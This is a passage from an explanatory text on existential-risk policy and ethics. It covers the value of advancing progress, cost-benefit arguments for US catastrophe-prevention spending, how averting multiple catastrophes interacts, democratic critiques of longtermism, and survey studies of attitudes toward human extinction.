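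Advancements, which bring all of progress forward in time, are rarely as good a use of effort as reducing existential risk. An advancement of one year might take something like a year's work by everyone alive. In the example, it is worth about as much as improving the odds of survival by one part in a million, which looks far easier.

### When faster progress does harm

An advancement can even make the future worse. If everything happens a year sooner, humanity in effect skips the coming year, worth 1 unit in the example. If something outside human control, such as the death of the Sun, fixes the end date, humanity gets an extra year at the end, worth 10. The net gain is then 9, but there would be a net loss if the final years were worse than the present.

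If progress also brings the end forward by a year, there is no extra year, and the advancement loses 1 unit. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the hypothetical example of a future technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery. A 1% speed-up would lose far more, about 79,000 units, because humanity would pass through all the same stages but spend less time at each.

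The answer changes again if skipping a year also avoids that year's danger. Suppose the coming year carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction from weapons that later generations would know how to control. Avoiding that risk is worth about 800 units, far more than the one unit lost.

Nobody knows which of these descriptions fits human progress as a whole, and Ord concludes that this uncertainty undermines the general case for advancing it. He suggests trying to learn how progress and extinction are connected, or advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others. Defensive technologies could lower existential risk if they arrived before the weapons they defend against, and moral progress could have permanent effects if it came before a lock-in.

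## How much should governments spend, and whose values should decide?

A government can decide what to spend on preventing catastrophes without first settling how much the far future is worth. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (in Greaves et al., eds., 2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more than it does even if future generations do not matter at all.

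### The case from present lives

Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least five billion people. They rely mainly on Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 5% for a full-scale nuclear war and 3% for an engineered pandemic. If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so each person would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such an event. An American's risk of being killed in one over the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

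They propose a programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. The benefit is

population × cut in each person's risk × value of a statistical life
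= 330 million × 0.055% × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion.

The $7 million is the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range. To be cautious, Shulman and Thornley also assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion, still more than the cost. With assumptions they consider more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

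On the cautious figures, the programme costs each American about $1,200 and is worth about $2,000 to them. The value of a statistical life is a fair measure here because it applies to small changes in risk, and each person's risk falls by only about 1 in 18,000 a year.

The 0.1-point cut in risk is the weakest number, since it is a judgement about what the programme would achieve. On the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it cuts risk by about 0.06 points, or 3% of the decade's risk on Ord's estimates. But the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, or about 0.13% per decade. If events that kill five billion people are no more likely than that, the programme has to remove nearly half of the risk to break even.

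Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are also probabilities of existential catastrophe, so they include a permanent AI takeover that killed nobody but exclude a pandemic that killed five billion people if the survivors recovered.

The case for the pandemic measures, which make up over 90% of the itemised cost, is the most secure because it does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1%. Cutting it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

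### Where democracies should stop

Strong longtermism would justify spending much more. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 10¹¹ lives in expectation. At $4,000 per life, the cost of saving one with bed nets, that cut is worth $400 trillion, about 600 times the cautious figure above. Governments could spend such sums on large salaries for researchers who agree to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, or on underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, they would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care.

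Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject such a policy, and that imposing it on them would be wrong. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it is based on what citizens will pay for their own safety. They also argue that following it would reduce existential risk by almost as much, since the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test and additional ones achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

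Reducing risk "almost as much" would not satisfy a strong longtermist, because a remaining risk of 0.001 percentage points still represents a billion expected lives in a future of 10¹⁴. The case for spending no more than that therefore has to rest mainly on the argument from democracy. A longtermist might also object that only the argument from huge numbers of future lives implies unlimited sacrifice. Someone who wants humanity to survive because of what earlier generations gave up for it need not accept that conclusion. But a finance ministry cannot work out how much to spend from such reasons.

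Some projects, such as refuges where a small group could survive a disaster and later rebuild, would do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend as much on these as citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice has used a similar method, counting what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the annual budget for refuges and similar projects would be $1.65 billion. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to commit to this limit in politics, so that other citizens do not have to fear what they would do with power.

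The value of a reduction in risk to a country depends on its population. A reduction worth $646 billion to the United States is worth about $10 billion to a country of five million people, assuming the same value per life. Small countries therefore have little reason to pay for global safety on their own, though a group of countries could share the cost of measures too expensive for any one of them.

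### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Cost-benefit analysis usually considers each project separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can fail when the projects are large, because averting one catastrophe changes the value of averting the others.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date, and each will halve consumption. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both today and at the later date. Utility is −1/C, the function in Weitzman's example, and welfare is the sum of utility at the two dates.

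| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project costs 35% of consumption. Society would give up as much as 40% to avert either catastrophe while the other still threatens, so either project is worthwhile on its own. Averting one is still better than averting both, because paying for the first project leaves society poorer and makes each further sacrifice harder to bear. Society would then give up only 33% of what remains to avert the second catastrophe, which is less than the 35% cost.

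If there had been only one catastrophe from the start, averting it would also have been worth only 33%, less than the price. Averting the first becomes worthwhile when there is a second because the second would leave people poorer and so less able to bear another loss. In Thorstad's biosecurity example, by contrast, the other dangers reduce the value of removing any one of them.

Martin and Pindyck's full model has disasters that strike repeatedly at random. Let w be the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever to avert one kind of disaster, and τ the share it would actually have to give up. With the same utility function, they define

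benefit B = 1/(1 − w) − 1 and cost K = 1/(1 − τ) − 1.

Society should avert the set of disasters with the highest score, where the score is

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

The benefits of separate projects add but their costs multiply, so the total cost can outgrow the total benefit as society takes on more projects. In one of their examples (the names of the catastrophes are added here), averting plagues is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Averting wars and averting droughts are each worth 37.5% and cost 20%.

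| Disasters averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Wars only | 1.28 |
| Plagues only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Plagues and wars | 1.39 |
| Wars and droughts | 1.41 |

A government that could avert only one kind of disaster should avert plagues. But the best combination of projects leaves plagues out, so a government that starts with plagues and then adds other projects will miss it. In general, a government has to compare every possible combination to find the best one.

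Many small projects can cause the same problem. If society faces a long list of disasters, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%, it should avert only about 17 of them.

Martin and Pindyck apply their rule to rough estimates for seven real dangers. With the utility function above, society should avert pandemics, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. If people are considerably more averse to risk, averting a climate catastrophe becomes worthwhile, while averting bioterrorism and storms no longer does. Some of the estimates are speculative, so these results are not policy advice, but they show that the choice can depend on people's attitude to risk, which experts on climate or terrorism cannot decide for them.

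Shulman and Thornley's programme largely avoids this problem because it would cost about $40 billion a year, or around 0.1% of American output, which is too little to make people noticeably poorer. The interaction matters more for projects such as replacing fossil fuels, or for a government that wants to fund dozens of programmes at once.

### Whose values define the danger?

Under Shulman and Thornley's proposal, citizens' preferences set the budget. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp also want citizens to help decide which risks are worth taking. They were working in the field when they criticised it in *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

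The 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* traces the field's dominant "techno-utopian approach" to three beliefs: total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the view that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the limits of human biology). Cremer and Kemp argue that these beliefs have shaped the definition of existential risk. For example, Bostrom's definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as extinction. He could reply that the two need not be equally bad, but his maxipok rule treats them alike.

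Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share the three beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. The second survey covered only members, and Cremer and Kemp accept that nobody knows how many other people agree with the association. They also accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they argue that relying on one minority's values is dangerous when moral theories conflict and the decisions affect everyone.

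Ord's definition leaves open what humanity's potential is. He suggests making humanity safe first and then holding a "Long Reflection" on what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot identify threats to humanity's potential until they have decided what that potential is. They concede that nearly everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, such as extinction, but expect much less agreement about the rest.

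They also think the approach encourages dangerous remedies. If giving up technological progress is itself an existential catastrophe, a ban on dangerous technology can look as bad as the danger. They criticise Ord for recommending research on how to make advanced AI safe instead of measures to delay or stop it. Many in the field think such bans are unrealistic and prefer to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can predict the dangers of new technologies well enough to develop them in the right order. They cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification as evidence that states can hold a technology back.

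Cremer and Kemp also worry about authoritarian government. Fear of terrorism helped to pass the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and fear of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let one person order a nuclear strike. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered a world in which weapons that could devastate civilisation had become easy to make. He described a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials watch for anyone building such a weapon. Cremer and Kemp fear that aspiring autocrats could use ideas like this to undermine democracy, and they find little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

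They make four proposals:

- Study the probability of extinction and other catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society.
- State the moral and factual assumptions behind every risk analysis.
- Adopt methods from climate science and disaster research, which examine how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what harm the response might do, as well as the hazard itself.
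- Bring people with different values into the field, and put its policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

One reply is that researchers explore ideas and do not make decisions. Cremer and Kemp answer that the field seeks influence and already has some, including on a report by the UN Secretary-General. A better reply is that longtermists can reject authoritarian remedies for their own reasons. MacAskill and Assadi, for example, argue against maxipok from within longtermism by describing a world government that prevents extinction but locks in authoritarian control. This answers the charge that longtermism must favour such remedies, but not the worry that someone might misuse longtermism.

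Democratic control also has a weakness, because people who are not yet born cannot take part in decisions. Living citizens have a strong interest in avoiding disasters that could kill them, but less reason to prevent slow harms that will arrive after their deaths. Cost-benefit analysis has the same weakness, and it also gives more weight to the preferences of rich people, who can pay more than poor people to avoid the same risk.

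### What do people think about extinction?

Cremer and Kemp's claim about public values is partly testable. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. When asked how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, they gave an average answer of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. But their average answer to whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence was 4.5, close to the neutral midpoint of 4.

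The main experiments adapted Parfit's comparison of two wars. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Anyone who chose the last two found extinction "uniquely bad", as Parfit did.

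Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the "utopia" version, survival led to a very long future without war, crime or sadness, even after a catastrophe that killed 80%. The table gives the share of respondents who found extinction uniquely bad.

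| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Nobody can have children | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people respectively. In the two public samples, every increase over the basic version was statistically significant except the one for American participants who considered infertility. Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, the difference between the two versions was not significant.

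The first row supports Cremer and Kemp. People who work on existential risk, or care most about it, have an unusual view of why extinction is bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that other people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term, and that they might agree with Parfit if they thought more carefully. Participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

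The experiments do not settle what people would conclude after careful thought. The basic version does not mention recovery, so participants who doubted that the survivors could rebuild would have had less reason to find extinction uniquely bad. The utopia version states that the population will return to its original size. The reminder, which mentions a long future but not that it might contain great suffering, more than doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. Whoever writes the briefing for a citizens' assembly could likewise have a large effect on its result.

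The American participants in the first study also rated work on reducing extinction risk as more important to fund than other areas of government, such as education and health care, with an average of 5.4 out of 7. But they were not asked about a specific cost, and a survey would need to ask about $5 a year for refuges to find out whether Americans would pay it. British and American samples also cannot show what people elsewhere think, and Cremer and Kemp's argument is about humanity as a whole.
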